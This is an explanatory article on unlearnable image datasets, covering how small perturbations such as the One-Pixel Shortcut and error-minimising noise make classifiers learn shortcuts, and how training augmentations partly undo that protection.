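# Shortcut learning in unlearnable datasets, and whether simple image transformations undo it

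## What is an unlearnable dataset, and what is it meant to prevent?

An unlearnable dataset is a set of labelled images with small added changes, called perturbations, that are meant to make the images useless for training an image classifier. The images look normal to a person, but a neural network trained on them learns the perturbations instead of the objects in the pictures. It then does very well on the altered images and badly on ordinary photographs, which have no perturbations. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) introduced the name in *Unlearnable Examples*. They wanted a selfie to still work as a profile picture but be useless to a company that collects it to train a face recogniser.

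Collection of this kind already happens on a large scale. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) mentions a private company that gathered more than three billion face images for commercial face recognition without asking the people in them. The law offers remedies, mostly after the fact. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective perturbations, points to the lawsuits *Andersen v. Stability AI* and *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, and to the EU AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training content. An owner who wants to act earlier has to change the image before it goes online. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) suggests that social media companies could protect their users this way and also keep competitors from profiting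 from scraped user data.

### Who moves first, and what each side knows

The protector owns some images and alters them before publishing them. The trainer collects the published images with their labels and wants a classifier that works on ordinary images. Papers differ on which of the two is the attacker. Huang and colleagues call the protector the "defender", while Fowl and colleagues call it the "poisoner" and the trainer the "victim". Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, also treat the protector as the defender, so they count a method for undoing the protection as an attack. Unlearnable datasets have other names too, and *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) lists availability attacks, perturbative availability poisons, generalization attacks and delusive attacks as roughly equivalent terms.

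The protector acts first and only once. In the setting of Huang and colleagues, it has full access to its own images but cannot see the rest of the training set, interfere with training, or change an image after releasing it. The trainer then controls everything else, including the network architecture, the starting weights, the training routine, and any preprocessing of the images. Fowl and colleagues assume that the protector knows none of these choices. The protector therefore computes its perturbations on its own network, called a surrogate model, and hopes that they also work on the trainer's. The trainer benefits from acting second because it can study the released images at length.

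### What the protector is trying to achieve

A classifier assigns each image a probability for every possible label, and the training loss measures how far these probabilities are from the correct labels. For one image, the usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. It is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent, which calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times on small batches of images. The network can therefore learn to use anything in the images that helps lower the loss, whether or not a person would consider it part of the picture.

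The protector wants this procedure to succeed on the altered images and to produce a bad classifier. Fowl and colleagues write the aim as a two-level objective:

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(x;\theta(\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

In the lower line, the trainer looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the network $F$ the smallest total loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the altered images. Each altered image is an original image $x_i$, with label $y_i$, plus a perturbation $\delta_i$ added by the protector. The resulting weights, $\theta(\delta)$, depend on which perturbations the protector chose. In the upper line, the protector picks the perturbations from the permitted set $S$ that make the trained network do as badly as possible on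 unaltered images. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of ordinary images with their labels.

Nobody can solve this two-level objective exactly for a deep network. To improve the perturbations by a single step, the protector would have to run the whole training, trace each pixel's influence on the final weights back through every weight update, and repeat this for the next step. The problem is manageable for simpler models, and *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* cites a 2012 result by Biggio and colleagues showing that one well-chosen training example could badly disrupt a support vector machine. Methods for deep networks replace the two-level objective with something easier to compute.

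The formula also slightly overstates the protection, since it specifies one network $F$ and the trainer is free to use another. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) set a stricter requirement in *SoK*, a systematisation of research on keeping data out of models. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the trained model should perform no better than some small number $\tau$ on clean data, whatever training algorithm the trainer uses. They add that in practice a protector can measure $\tau$ only on the networks and algorithms it tries.

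### How large a perturbation may be

Without a limit on the changes, the protector could paint every image black. The set $S$ defines this limit, called the perturbation budget, and there are three common ways to measure it. For example, if the protector changes a pixel's red, green and blue values from 120, 64 and 200 to 128, 56 and 203, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the changes are 8, 8 and 3.

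An L∞ budget limits only the largest change to any single colour value, which is 8 here. Papers usually rescale colour values from 0 to 1 and write this as 8/255. An L2 budget limits the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is about 11.7 here. An L0 budget limits the number of pixels changed, which is one here.

The three measures can rank the same perturbations very differently. If the protector turns only that pixel pure white, the largest change is 191, about 24 times the L∞ budget of 8. Shifting every colour value in a 32×32 image by 8 stays within that budget, but the shift is larger than the white-pixel change by the other two measures. Its L2 size is about 443, compared with about 240 for the white pixel, and its L0 count is 1,024 pixels, compared with one.

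Most papers use a perturbation budget of L∞ = 8/255, which Huang and colleagues adopt from earlier research as invisible to people. Changes of that size may be slightly visible, since Fowl and colleagues describe half that budget as "almost imperceptible".

A second choice is whether images share a perturbation. A class-wise perturbation is the same for every image with a given label, so a dataset with ten classes needs ten patterns. A sample-wise perturbation differs from image to image. Huang and colleagues tested both kinds with plain random noise. A separate pattern for each image hardly disturbed the network. One pattern per class stopped it from learning useful content because the noise, though meaningless, predicted the label. Even then, stopping training early, at around the fifteenth pass over the data, could still produce a decent classifier. Class-wise patterns take less work to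 make but are easier to remove. Yu and colleagues note that a trainer who obtains the original of one protected image can recover the pattern and remove it from all the others that carry it.

### CIFAR-10, the usual test bed

Most results in this literature come from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes, such as airplane and cat, with 50,000 training images and a separate test set. Researchers usually train ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier with 18 layers, and measure its clean test accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly. Low accuracy means that the protection worked, and random guessing gives 10%.

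Fowl and colleagues measured an accuracy of 94.56% for a ResNet-18 trained on unaltered images and 90.52% for one trained on images with sample-wise random noise, so random noise alone does little harm. Accuracy fell to 19.85% with the perturbations of Huang and colleagues, and to 6.25% with those of Fowl and colleagues. Guessing would score about 10%, so a network that scores lower must have learned something systematic and misleading. The problem is not visible during training, because the networks reached about 99.99% accuracy on the altered training images. ResNet-18 then recognised only 6.16% of the unaltered originals of those images.

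A network trained on an unlearnable dataset should always be compared with the same network trained on clean data. In *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues found that ViT-Tiny, a small transformer, reached 77.57% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, while ResNet-18 reached 94.50%. An accuracy of 70% would therefore be a large drop for ResNet-18 but a small one for ViT-Tiny.

Results on thumbnails also may not carry over to larger pictures. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs, Huang and colleagues reported that their class-wise perturbations cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 76.52% to 2.70%. Zhang and colleagues tried the same kind of perturbation on a different set of 100 classes and got 47.26%, against 63.42% for clean training. Training details also differed, so this wasn't an exact replication, but a gap this wide is a reason to treat any single figure as specific to its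 set-up.

### Protecting part of the data

In the standard experiment, the protector alters every training image. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) acknowledges that in practice only some of the data may be protected, and the protection is then weaker. When Huang and colleagues altered 40% of CIFAR-10 with sample-wise perturbations and left the rest unchanged, ResNet-18 still reached 93.10% accuracy. With 80% altered, it reached 86.85%.

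Despite this result, a comparison with training on the clean images alone suggests that the protection did not fail in the 80% experiment. The 10,000 clean images gave 84.30% accuracy by themselves. Adding 40,000 protected images raised that by about two and a half points, where 40,000 ordinary ones would have raised it by more than ten. The protected images contributed little, and the trainer did not need them. Fowl and colleagues saw the same pattern with their perturbations, and note that a trainer may well have clean images from an earlier round of scraping.

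Whether protection works depends on what the protector hopes to prevent. Huang and colleagues trained a face recogniser on ordinary photos of 10,525 people and protected photos of 50 others. It recognised unaltered photos of the 50 people 16% of the time, against 86% for everyone else. But it could still judge fairly well whether two photos of them showed the same person, because the other 10,525 people had supplied enough faces to learn what distinguishes one face from another. That ability nearly vanished only when every face in the training set was perturbed. The standard measure, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, then fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321. An individual can therefore hope to keep their own pictures from being useful, but preventing the trainer from building a good model at all requires control of nearly the whole training set, which a platform might have and a single user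 does not.

### Natural and planted shortcuts

The usual explanation for why a network learns a faint pattern instead of the ship in the picture is shortcut learning, which researchers knew from accidental cases before anyone caused it on purpose. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. One of its examples is a network that classifies cows well in pictures of pastures but fails when the cow is somewhere else, such as on a beach. Most cows in the training photos stood on grass, so detecting grass was a good way to lower the loss.

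Geirhos and colleagues also built a toy example. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the image, and moons in the top left or bottom right. A small network classified new images of this kind accurately, but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to use position. Nothing in the training images identified shape as the intended rule, since shape, position and even the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all predicted the correct label.

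A test set split off from the same collection will not reveal such a rule, since it contains the same grass. A trainer who sets aside some of the scraped images as a check can have the same problem. Those images may also come from the protector and contain the same kind of perturbations, so a model that relies on the perturbations can still score very well on them.

In an unlearnable dataset, the protector adds the shortcut, whereas grass occurs naturally in photos of cows. Yu and colleagues stress that the added shortcut is also too faint to see and lies on top of the image's real content instead of beside it. Before their experiments, there was no direct evidence that networks would use such a shortcut. It is also more reliable than a natural shortcut during training, but less useful afterwards. A class-wise perturbation accompanies its label in every altered image, while cows stand on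 grass only in most photos. After training, a network that relies on grass can still recognize many cows, because many ordinary cow photos contain it. No ordinary photo contains the protector's pattern, so a network that relies on that pattern alone has no basis for classifying them.

### Backdoors, adversarial examples and unlearning

Backdoor attacks also tamper with training images, but for nearly the opposite purpose. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small pattern, to some of the training data. The resulting model gives the attacker's chosen output for images with the trigger but remains accurate on ordinary images, so Huang and colleagues rule out backdoors as a way to protect data.

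An adversarial example is usually an input that someone has altered slightly so that an already trained model misclassifies it. With an unlearnable dataset, the model is trained on altered images and tested on unaltered ones. Fowl and colleagues made their unlearnable dataset out of adversarial examples, so the difference lies in how the images are used rather than in the images themselves.

Machine unlearning, despite the similar name, is a different technique that removes the influence of particular data from a model that has already learned from them. *SoK* treats it as the later stage of the same effort, for data that a model learned despite the protection applied at release.

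### How researchers sort the methods

Perturbations for unlearnable datasets fall into three families. Error-minimising perturbations (EM), which Huang and colleagues introduced, push the training loss on each image close to zero so that the network has little left to learn. Error-maximising perturbations are adversarial examples used as training data, and the targeted version, TAP, pushes each image towards a chosen wrong class. Synthetic perturbations are generated by a rule, without a surrogate model. They include linearly separable patch patterns (LSP), autoregressive textures (AR) and the One-Pixel Shortcut (OPS), which changes one pixel per image.

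The two overviews from 2026 group the methods somewhat differently. *SoK* has an error-based group containing the EM and error-maximising families, a distribution-based group made up mainly of synthetic shortcuts, and a representation-based group, whose methods move an image's internal features away from their original position or towards those of another image. *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, by Zhang and colleagues, also has error-based methods and "structured shortcuts", but adds a training-guided group, which builds on the course of training itself, and a group for images that people want to keep out of image generators. Some methods fall into different groups in the two overviews. For example, NTGA, which approximates how a trained network will generalise, is error-maximising in the first and training-guided in the second.

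Both overviews apply the term "shortcut" only to the synthetic patterns, based on how the perturbation is constructed. Yu and colleagues use the term for a perturbation's effect on the network, and they argue that error-minimising and error-maximising perturbations are shortcuts too.

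## How can one altered pixel per image stop a network from learning?

A shortcut can be as small as one pixel. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) chose a pixel position and a colour for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, then set that pixel to that colour in every training image of the class. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images classified 15.56% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 94.01% when trained on the original images.

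Earlier work showed that changing a single pixel can make an already trained network misclassify a particular image. With the One-Pixel Shortcut (OPS), the protector changes the pixel before training and makes the same change to thousands of images. OPS is the easiest unlearnable dataset to analyse because the whole cue is one position and one colour. An experimenter can vary each separately and see which one the network relies on.

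### Choosing the pixel

The protector handles one class at a time. Wu and colleagues could not solve the unrestricted problem directly, so they considered only colours whose red, green and blue values are each at the minimum (0) or maximum (1). That leaves eight colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions, so there are 8,192 combinations of position and colour to try.

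A good combination changes the pixel a lot, and by a similar amount in every image of the class. For an image $x$, a position $p$ and a new colour $\xi$, the size of the change is

$$d(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big|x_j(p)-\xi_j\big|$$

where $j$ runs over red, green and blue, $x_j(p)$ is the old value and $\xi_j$ the new one. The protector calculates $d$ for every image in the class and gives the combination a score:

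$$\text{score}(p,\xi)=\frac{\text{mean of } d(x) \text{ over the class}}{\text{variance of } d(x) \text{ over the class}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the class "ship" contains only four images instead of 5,000. At a position near the top, where the sky is, the four pixels are (0.7, 0.8, 0.9), (0.6, 0.8, 1.0), (0.8, 0.8, 0.9) and (0.7, 0.7, 0.9). Turning the first pixel black changes it by 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.4. The other three change by 2.4, 2.5 and 2.3. The mean is 2.4 and the variance 0.005, which gives a score of 480. Here is how that compares with three other combinations:

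| Position and new colour | Change in each of the four images | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky, black | 2.4, 2.4, 2.5, 2.3 | 2.40 | 0.005 | 480 |
| Sky, yellow | 1.4, 1.6, 1.3, 1.5 | 1.45 | 0.0125 | 116 |
| White cabin, black | 3.0, 2.8, 2.9, 2.1 | 2.70 | 0.125 | 21.6 |
| Hull, black | 2.7, 0.4, 1.1, 1.4 | 1.40 | 0.695 | 2.0 |

Turning the sky pixel black gets the highest score. Turning the cabin pixel black makes a larger change on average, but the change varies more from ship to ship, and dividing by the variance removes most of the score. The protector now makes the sky pixel black in every ship image and repeats the search for the next class. The published algorithm does not check that two classes have received different pixels, although they are unlikely to receive the same one of the 8,192 candidates.

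Wu and colleagues call the altered pixel imperceptible. It meets an L0 budget of one pixel but exceeds the usual L∞ budget many times over. The score also tends to be higher at visible spots, since a pixel that contrasts strongly and consistently with the original often lies on a plain background.

The search is fast because it uses only the images, without a surrogate model. It took about 30 seconds, compared with about half an hour for error-minimising perturbations (EM). The protector does not need the whole dataset to choose the pixels. When Wu and colleagues ran the search on 1% of the training images and then altered all of them, accuracy fell to 32.87%. Adding random noise to the images outside that 1%, as users might do before uploading them, made almost no difference. A platform could therefore choose its pixels from a small early sample and alter new pictures as they arrive, though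 the protection would be somewhat weaker.

### What the trained network responds to

The effect occurs across different kinds of network. Wu and colleagues trained six architectures on the OPS images, from LeNet-5, a small network that reaches only 70.27% on clean data, to two compact vision transformers. Clean test accuracy fell to between 11.45% and 22.19%, lower in every case than with EM perturbations. The EM perturbations, which they had computed on a ResNet-18, worked best against that architecture (19.58%, compared with 23.72% to 27.60% for the other five). OPS uses no such surrogate network, and it did the most damage to DenseNet-121, which is much deeper than ResNet-18.

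Making the network larger did not help, even though a larger network has spare capacity to learn the ship along with the pixel. Wu and colleagues trained six versions of one architecture, WideResNet, with 0.37 million to 145.84 million weights. Accuracy stayed between 14.74% and 21.75%, with no clear trend with size. Even a ResNet-18 that had already learned from clean CIFAR-10 stopped generalising after further training on the OPS images.

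A network trained on clean data classified 99.52% of the OPS training images correctly, so the altered pixel removes practically none of the information about ships and frogs. A network trained on OPS images relies on the pixel instead of that information, because gradient descent tends to favour the cue that is easiest to learn.

Low accuracy alone does not prove that the network has learned the pixel, because a network that had learned nothing would also do badly. To test this, Wu and colleagues moved the perturbation from each training image to another image, chosen at random, and labelled the result with the perturbation's original class. A frog with a ship's perturbation, for example, would be labelled "ship". A network that relies on the picture should get about 10% of these labels right, because one random picture in ten belongs to the labelled class, while a network that relies only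 on the perturbation should get nearly all of them right.

The network trained on clean images scored 9.82% on the shuffled OPS set and 9.97% on a shuffled EM set, as expected. The EM-trained network matched the perturbation's label 48.97% of the time, and the OPS-trained network 72.43% of the time. Both networks rely heavily on the perturbation, the OPS-trained one more so. Each learned only its own cue, scoring about 10% on shuffled images with the other method's perturbations.

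The 72.43% may understate how much the network depends on the pixel. By the paper's definition, the new image receives the change in colour rather than the colour itself. In the invented example, adding (−0.7, −0.8, −0.9) turns the first ship's sky pixel black. Adding the same change to a white pixel in a frog picture gives (0.3, 0.2, 0.1), which is dark brown. The network learned to associate black with ships, so the shuffled images often contain only something close to the cue.

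### Position counts for more than colour

The pixel has a fixed position and a fixed colour within each class. Wu and colleagues removed one of these at a time. Accuracy was 46.22% when the pixel kept the position found by the search but had a random colour in each image. It was 85.34%, less than nine points below clean training, when the pixel had a fixed colour for each class but a different position in each image. A fixed position is therefore a fairly strong cue by itself, while a fixed colour is a weak one. This makes sense because many pictures naturally contain a black or white pixel somewhere, so its presence alone is weak evidence of the class.

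They also tested whether the search matters by giving each class a random position and a random colour, both fixed across all its images. Over ten runs, accuracy averaged 50.67%, with a standard deviation of 11.29 points. The searched pixel's result, 15.56%, is just over three standard deviations below that average. A pixel at a random position may barely differ from the original, or differ only in some images, which gives the network a less reliable cue. The random pixels lowered accuracy no more than searched positions with random colours did, even though their colour was also fixed. Much of OPS's effect therefore comes from choosing a position where the change stands out.

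The altered pixel is not always at exactly the same coordinates during training, because the standard training routine randomly crops and mirrors the images. On CIFAR-10, these crops usually shift the image by only a few pixels. The network can evidently still use the pixel as a cue after small shifts and flips, and a stronger transformation is needed to prevent this.

### Why adversarial training fails and Cutout helps

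Someone who suspects a shortcut can change how they train the network. Wu and colleagues compared several such changes on clean images, EM images, OPS images and CIFAR-10-S, their dataset in which every image has both an EM perturbation and an OPS pixel. The figures are ResNet-18's percentage accuracies on clean test images.

| Training routine | OPS images | EM images | Both (CIFAR-10-S) | Unaltered images |
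|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.56 | 19.58 | 16.67 | 94.01 |
| L∞ adversarial training | 11.08 | 83.02 | 10.61 | 82.72 |
| Mixup | 33.13 | 38.18 | 23.23 | 94.75 |
| Cutout | 61.68 | 25.83 | 24.38 | 94.77 |
| RandAugment | 71.18 | 51.66 | 39.62 | 94.91 |
| RandAugment and Cutout | 79.70 | 36.26 | 33.85 | 94.86 |
| L∞ adversarial training and Cutout | 24.60 | 84.24 | 23.78 | 84.58 |
| L∞ adversarial training and RandAugment | 44.86 | 85.06 | 46.23 | 85.50 |

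In adversarial training, the trainer alters each image at every step to raise the network's loss, then trains the network on the result. Here the trainer could change each colour value by up to 8/255. EM perturbations have the same limit, so the trainer's changes can cancel or mask them. Accuracy returned to 83.02%, the level that adversarial training reaches on clean images.

Against OPS, the same routine gave 11.08%, which is worse than doing nothing. The trainer can raise a pixel that the protector has set to 0 only to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, so it still looks black and the cue remains. But the trainer's changes make the rest of the picture harder to learn from, as the drop from 94.01% to 82.72% on clean images shows. The network therefore probably relies on the pixel even more, which would also explain why adding adversarial training to Cutout or RandAugment made both much less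 effective against OPS.

Cutout blanks out a random square in each training image. When the square covers the altered pixel, the network can lower its loss on that image only by using the rest of the picture. A 16 × 16 square, for example, hides any given pixel away from the border about a quarter of the time. Cutout raised accuracy from 15.56% to 61.68%. RandAugment applies random transformations such as rotations, shifts and colour changes, which can change both the position and the colour of the pixel. It raised accuracy to 71.18%. Using both methods together raised it to 79.70%, still about 15 points below the same training on clean data. Mixup helped much less. It blends pairs of images and their labels, so a network can still detect a faded version of each altered pixel and match it to its share of the blended label.

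Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much of the image a perturbation covers. An EM perturbation covers the whole image, and they regard adversarial training as a global augmentation, meaning that it also works on the whole image. OPS is local, and a local augmentation such as Cutout can remove it. This distinction fits most of the table. Cutout barely weakens the EM perturbation because plenty of it remains outside the blank square.

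Their experiments with a different form of adversarial training suggest that the size of the permitted change matters at least as much as how it is spread across pixels. An L2 limit allows the whole change to go into one pixel, and if a network relies on a single pixel, altering that pixel is the quickest way to raise its loss. Accuracy on OPS images was 43.26% with a limit of 0.5, 50.29% with a limit of 1, and 73.70% with a limit of 2.

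The size of a one-pixel change makes these numbers plausible. Changing one pixel from black to white has an L2 size of √3, or about 1.73, and restoring the blackened sky pixel of the first invented ship takes about 1.39. Both changes fit within a limit of 2 but not within a limit of 1. At a limit of 2 the cue has no measurable effect, since the same training on clean images gave 73.45%. However, this training lowers accuracy by about 20 points compared with ordinary training on clean data, and RandAugment with Cutout gives a better classifier with less computation.

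### Adding pixels, and combining OPS with EM

A protector who expects Cutout can alter more pixels, so that a blank square rarely covers all of them. Under standard training, a second pixel made little difference because accuracy was already down to 15.24% with one. Three pixels lowered it to 9.74%, the level of guessing. Extra pixels had a larger effect when the trainer used augmentation. With Cutout, accuracy fell from 61.68% for one pixel to 39.99% for two, 25.42% for three and 20.15% for four. With RandAugment, the same increases lowered it from 71.18% to 46.45%, 34.66% and 33.51%. With Mixup, two pixels were enough to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing, at 9.99%. Wu and colleagues concede that each added pixel makes the alteration easier to see.

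CIFAR-10-S combines OPS and EM perturbations. OPS resists L∞ adversarial training but is weak against Cutout, and EM is the reverse, so the network can still learn a shortcut when the trainer uses either defense alone. Adversarial training reached 83.02% accuracy on EM images but 10.61% on CIFAR-10-S. Cutout reached 61.68% on OPS images but 24.38% on CIFAR-10-S. Combining adversarial training with augmentation helped, but the best result in the comparison was 46.23%, with RandAugment.

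Combining OPS with EM brings back the slow EM computation and the need for a surrogate model, so the protector loses the speed and independence that made OPS attractive. The accuracy figures don't reflect this drawback. The table also covers only changes to the training routine, most of them designed for other purposes, and includes no methods aimed at finding or erasing isolated pixels.

### Repeating the experiment

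Later papers also find that accuracy on CIFAR-10 collapses when networks are trained on OPS images, but they disagree on how far. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2023) reports 36.55% for ResNet-18, more than twice the original figure. It also shows that median filtering and JPEG compression largely undo OPS. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) uses a linear projection to remove the pixel's influence, and reports 15.35% without the projection. *SoK* (Zhang and colleagues) reports 32.88%, even with the two-pixel version.

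Differences in training settings do not neatly explain the spread in accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained for 200 passes over the data with an initial learning rate of 0.1. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Liu and colleagues trained for 60 passes with a rate of 0.025 and reported higher accuracy. Shorter training alone does not explain this, because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also stopped at 60 passes and matched the original result. The lower learning rate could be responsible, but Zhang and colleagues reached about the same accuracy as Liu and colleagues using 60 passes and a rate of 0.1, the same settings as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues. In another experiment in their paper, Liu and colleagues also report a clean test accuracy of 17.50% for a network trained on OPS images.

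Chance differences between training runs may therefore account for part of the gap. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with random pixels ten times, but they give a single figure for the searched pixel, so its normal variation is unknown. The disagreement is larger still for DenseNet-121, with an accuracy of 11.45% in the original paper and 40.03% in the measurements of Liu and colleagues. Even 40% is far below the 94% the network can reach, so the shortcut is clearly real. But a ten-point difference based on one run is weak evidence that OPS is better or worse than another method.

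The finding that L∞ adversarial training fails is much more consistent across papers. Liu and colleagues measured 14.41% accuracy and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues 11.77%, both close to the original 11.08%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues confirmed the result for CIFAR-10-S, with 20.11% under standard training and 12.22% under adversarial training. Liu and colleagues also confirmed that hiding part of the image helps. They got 67.94% with Cutout and 76.40% with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the labels accordingly.

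OPS, like other unlearnable datasets, is less effective when the trainer also has clean images. Liu and colleagues found that a network still reached 87.19% accuracy when OPS was applied to 80% of the training images, and 82.65% when it was applied to 90%. OPS works better when the protector can alter every image in a class. When Liu and colleagues altered all the automobile images and left the other nine classes clean, the network recognised only 28.90% of unaltered automobiles.

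Results disagree most on full-size photographs. Wu and colleagues tested OPS on the first 100 classes of ImageNet, altering one of the 50,176 pixels in each 224 × 224 image. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 76.18% to 9.68%, and ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 fell to similar levels. Zhang and colleagues altered two pixels per image on a different selection of 100 classes, and ResNet-18 still reached 56.86%, compared with 63.42% when trained on clean images.

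Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak protection to augmentations such as random cropping. Wu and colleagues had cropped every photograph around its centre, which leaves the altered pixel in the same place each time. In the later experiment, the trainer cut out a random part of each photograph and rescaled it to a fixed size, which can leave out the pixel or blend it into its neighbours. The network then learns what the objects look like from the pictures without a usable pixel. As Zhang and colleagues added more OPS images to the ImageNet training set, the network learned more about ordinary photographs, which the altered pixels were meant to prevent.

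## Why does a network take the shortcut, and do all such perturbations work this way?

A ResNet-18 trained on OPS images relies on one pixel even when a ship fills most of the picture. A model with only three weights behaves in the same way, and it is small enough to work out by hand. It gives each image the score

$$f = w\,s + u\,v\,c$$

and predicts class +1 if the score is positive and class −1 if it is negative. The cue $s$ stands for the protector's pixel and equals the label in every training image. The content $c$ stands for something like the outline of a ship and agrees with the label in 90% of images. The cue has a single weight, $w$. The content has to pass through two layers, so its weight is the product $uv$. Training starts from $w = 0$ and $u = v = 0.01$, which makes the content weight 0.0001.

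Suppose that training minimises the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, by gradient flow, which is gradient descent in infinitely small steps. The speed at which a weight grows then depends on how much it helps the correct answer and on the remaining error, meaning the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. While the content weight is tiny, the remaining error is practically the same for every image, $g = 1/(1+e^{w})$, and the weights grow at the rates

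$$\frac{dw}{dt} = g, \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = 0.8\,v\,g, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = 0.8\,u\,g$$

The factor 0.8 is the fraction of images whose content agrees with the label (0.9) minus the fraction whose content does not (0.1). Since $u$ and $v$ stay equal, dividing the rate for $u$ by the rate for $w$ gives $du/dw = 0.8u$, so $u = 0.01\,e^{0.8w}$.

When $w$ reaches 3, the model gives the correct label a probability of 95% on the training images. By then $u$ is only 0.11 and the content weight is 0.012, about 1/250 of the cue weight. The error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.047, which leaves little to drive further learning. Without the cue, the same amount of training would have raised the content weight to just over 2, and the model would classify 90% of new images correctly.

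In ordinary images, the pixel's value is unrelated to the label. If it is +1 or −1 at random, the score is close to 3 or −3 whatever the content, and the accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. Much longer training does not change this. The content weight reaches 1 after roughly 50 times as much training, when the cue weight $w$ is about 6.7, and then levels off near $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. At that level, the many images whose content agrees with the label push the content weight up as much as the few whose content disagrees push it down. The cue weight keeps growing, because a larger $w$ always lowers the loss a little more.

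The model leaves out some things that matter for real networks. The shortcut does harm only because ordinary images also contain pixel values that trigger it. If the pixel were 0 in those images, even a tiny content weight would decide the score, and accuracy would be 90%. The content is slow to learn because it needs two layers. If it needed only a single weight, starting at zero, that weight would at first grow 80% as fast as the cue's.

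The cue and the content also have the same size here, which is reasonable for a pixel turned black but not for a perturbation of 8/255. Each change in such a perturbation is faint, but a network can add them up. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a total of about 96 if the signs of the weights match those of the changes, whereas a single colour value can change by at most 1.

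### Lowering the loss, or raising it

Error-minimising perturbations (EM) leave gradient descent little error to learn from. To compute them, Huang and colleagues replaced the protector's two-level objective with one in which both levels lower the loss:

$$\min_{\delta\in S}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The protector starts with an untrained surrogate. In each round, it trains the surrogate for a few steps on the perturbed images, then holds the surrogate fixed and adjusts the perturbations. For each colour value, it calculates which direction lowers the loss, moves the value a small step that way, and limits the total change to 8/255. Yu and colleagues describe a version for ImageNet in which each round has 100 surrogate updates and 20 perturbation steps per image. The rounds continue until the loss is low enough. Because the surrogate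 has barely begun to learn, this procedure probably favours patterns that a network picks up in its first few updates.

The protector makes error-maximising perturbations using a surrogate that it has already trained on ordinary images and no longer changes. In the targeted version, TAP, the protector picks a wrong class for each image. For example, the protector might adjust a picture of a ship until the surrogate is confident that it shows a frog, then publish the picture with its correct label, "ship". The untargeted version only raises the surrogate's loss on the correct label. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* notes that adversarial examples made with 20 adjustment steps did not stop networks from learning, but those made with the 250 steps that Fowl and colleagues used did.

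EM makes the correct label easier to predict, and TAP makes a trained network predict a wrong one. Oddly, both produce unlearnable datasets, and Yu and colleagues looked for something the perturbations have in common.

### Perturbations that a linear classifier can sort

They subtracted the original images to isolate the perturbations, gave each perturbation its image's label, and trained a linear classifier on them. A linear classifier multiplies every colour value by a weight, adds up the results for each class, and picks the class with the highest total. It has no further layers, so it can use only the simplest cues, like $w\,s$ in the three-weight model.

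The classifier sorted EM, TAP, NTGA and DeepConfuse perturbations with 100% accuracy, and untargeted error-maximising ones with 91.5%. DeepConfuse trains a second network to generate the perturbations. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the classifier reached only 49.9%. All these accuracies were measured on the data the classifier was fitted to, so the low figure for ordinary images indicates that it could not memorise 50,000 examples.

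The perturbations' separability does not depend on the surrogate using ReLU. Most image classifiers use this activation function, which makes the network a patchwork of linear functions and so might have left linear patterns in the perturbations. When Yu and colleagues replaced it with tanh, a smooth function, the perturbations were still almost perfectly separable.

Although the perturbations are all linearly separable, they could work for some other reason. To find out, Yu and colleagues made perturbations designed only to be linearly separable.

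### Patch patterns made without a surrogate

To make these linearly separable perturbations (LSP), the protector needs only the labels and the size of the images. In the published algorithm, the pattern for a 32×32 image starts as a 5×5 grid of numbers. Each class gets a random corner of a 25-dimensional cube, where a corner is a list of 25 numbers that each take one of two values. The protector draws a separate point near that corner for every image, so perturbations within a class are similar but not identical. The protector then enlarges each number into an 8×8 block, crops the resulting 40×40 pattern to 32×32, and scales it down to make it faint. The final pattern has an L2 norm of about 1.3, while a perturbation within the L∞ budget of 8/255 can have an L2 norm of up to about 1.7.

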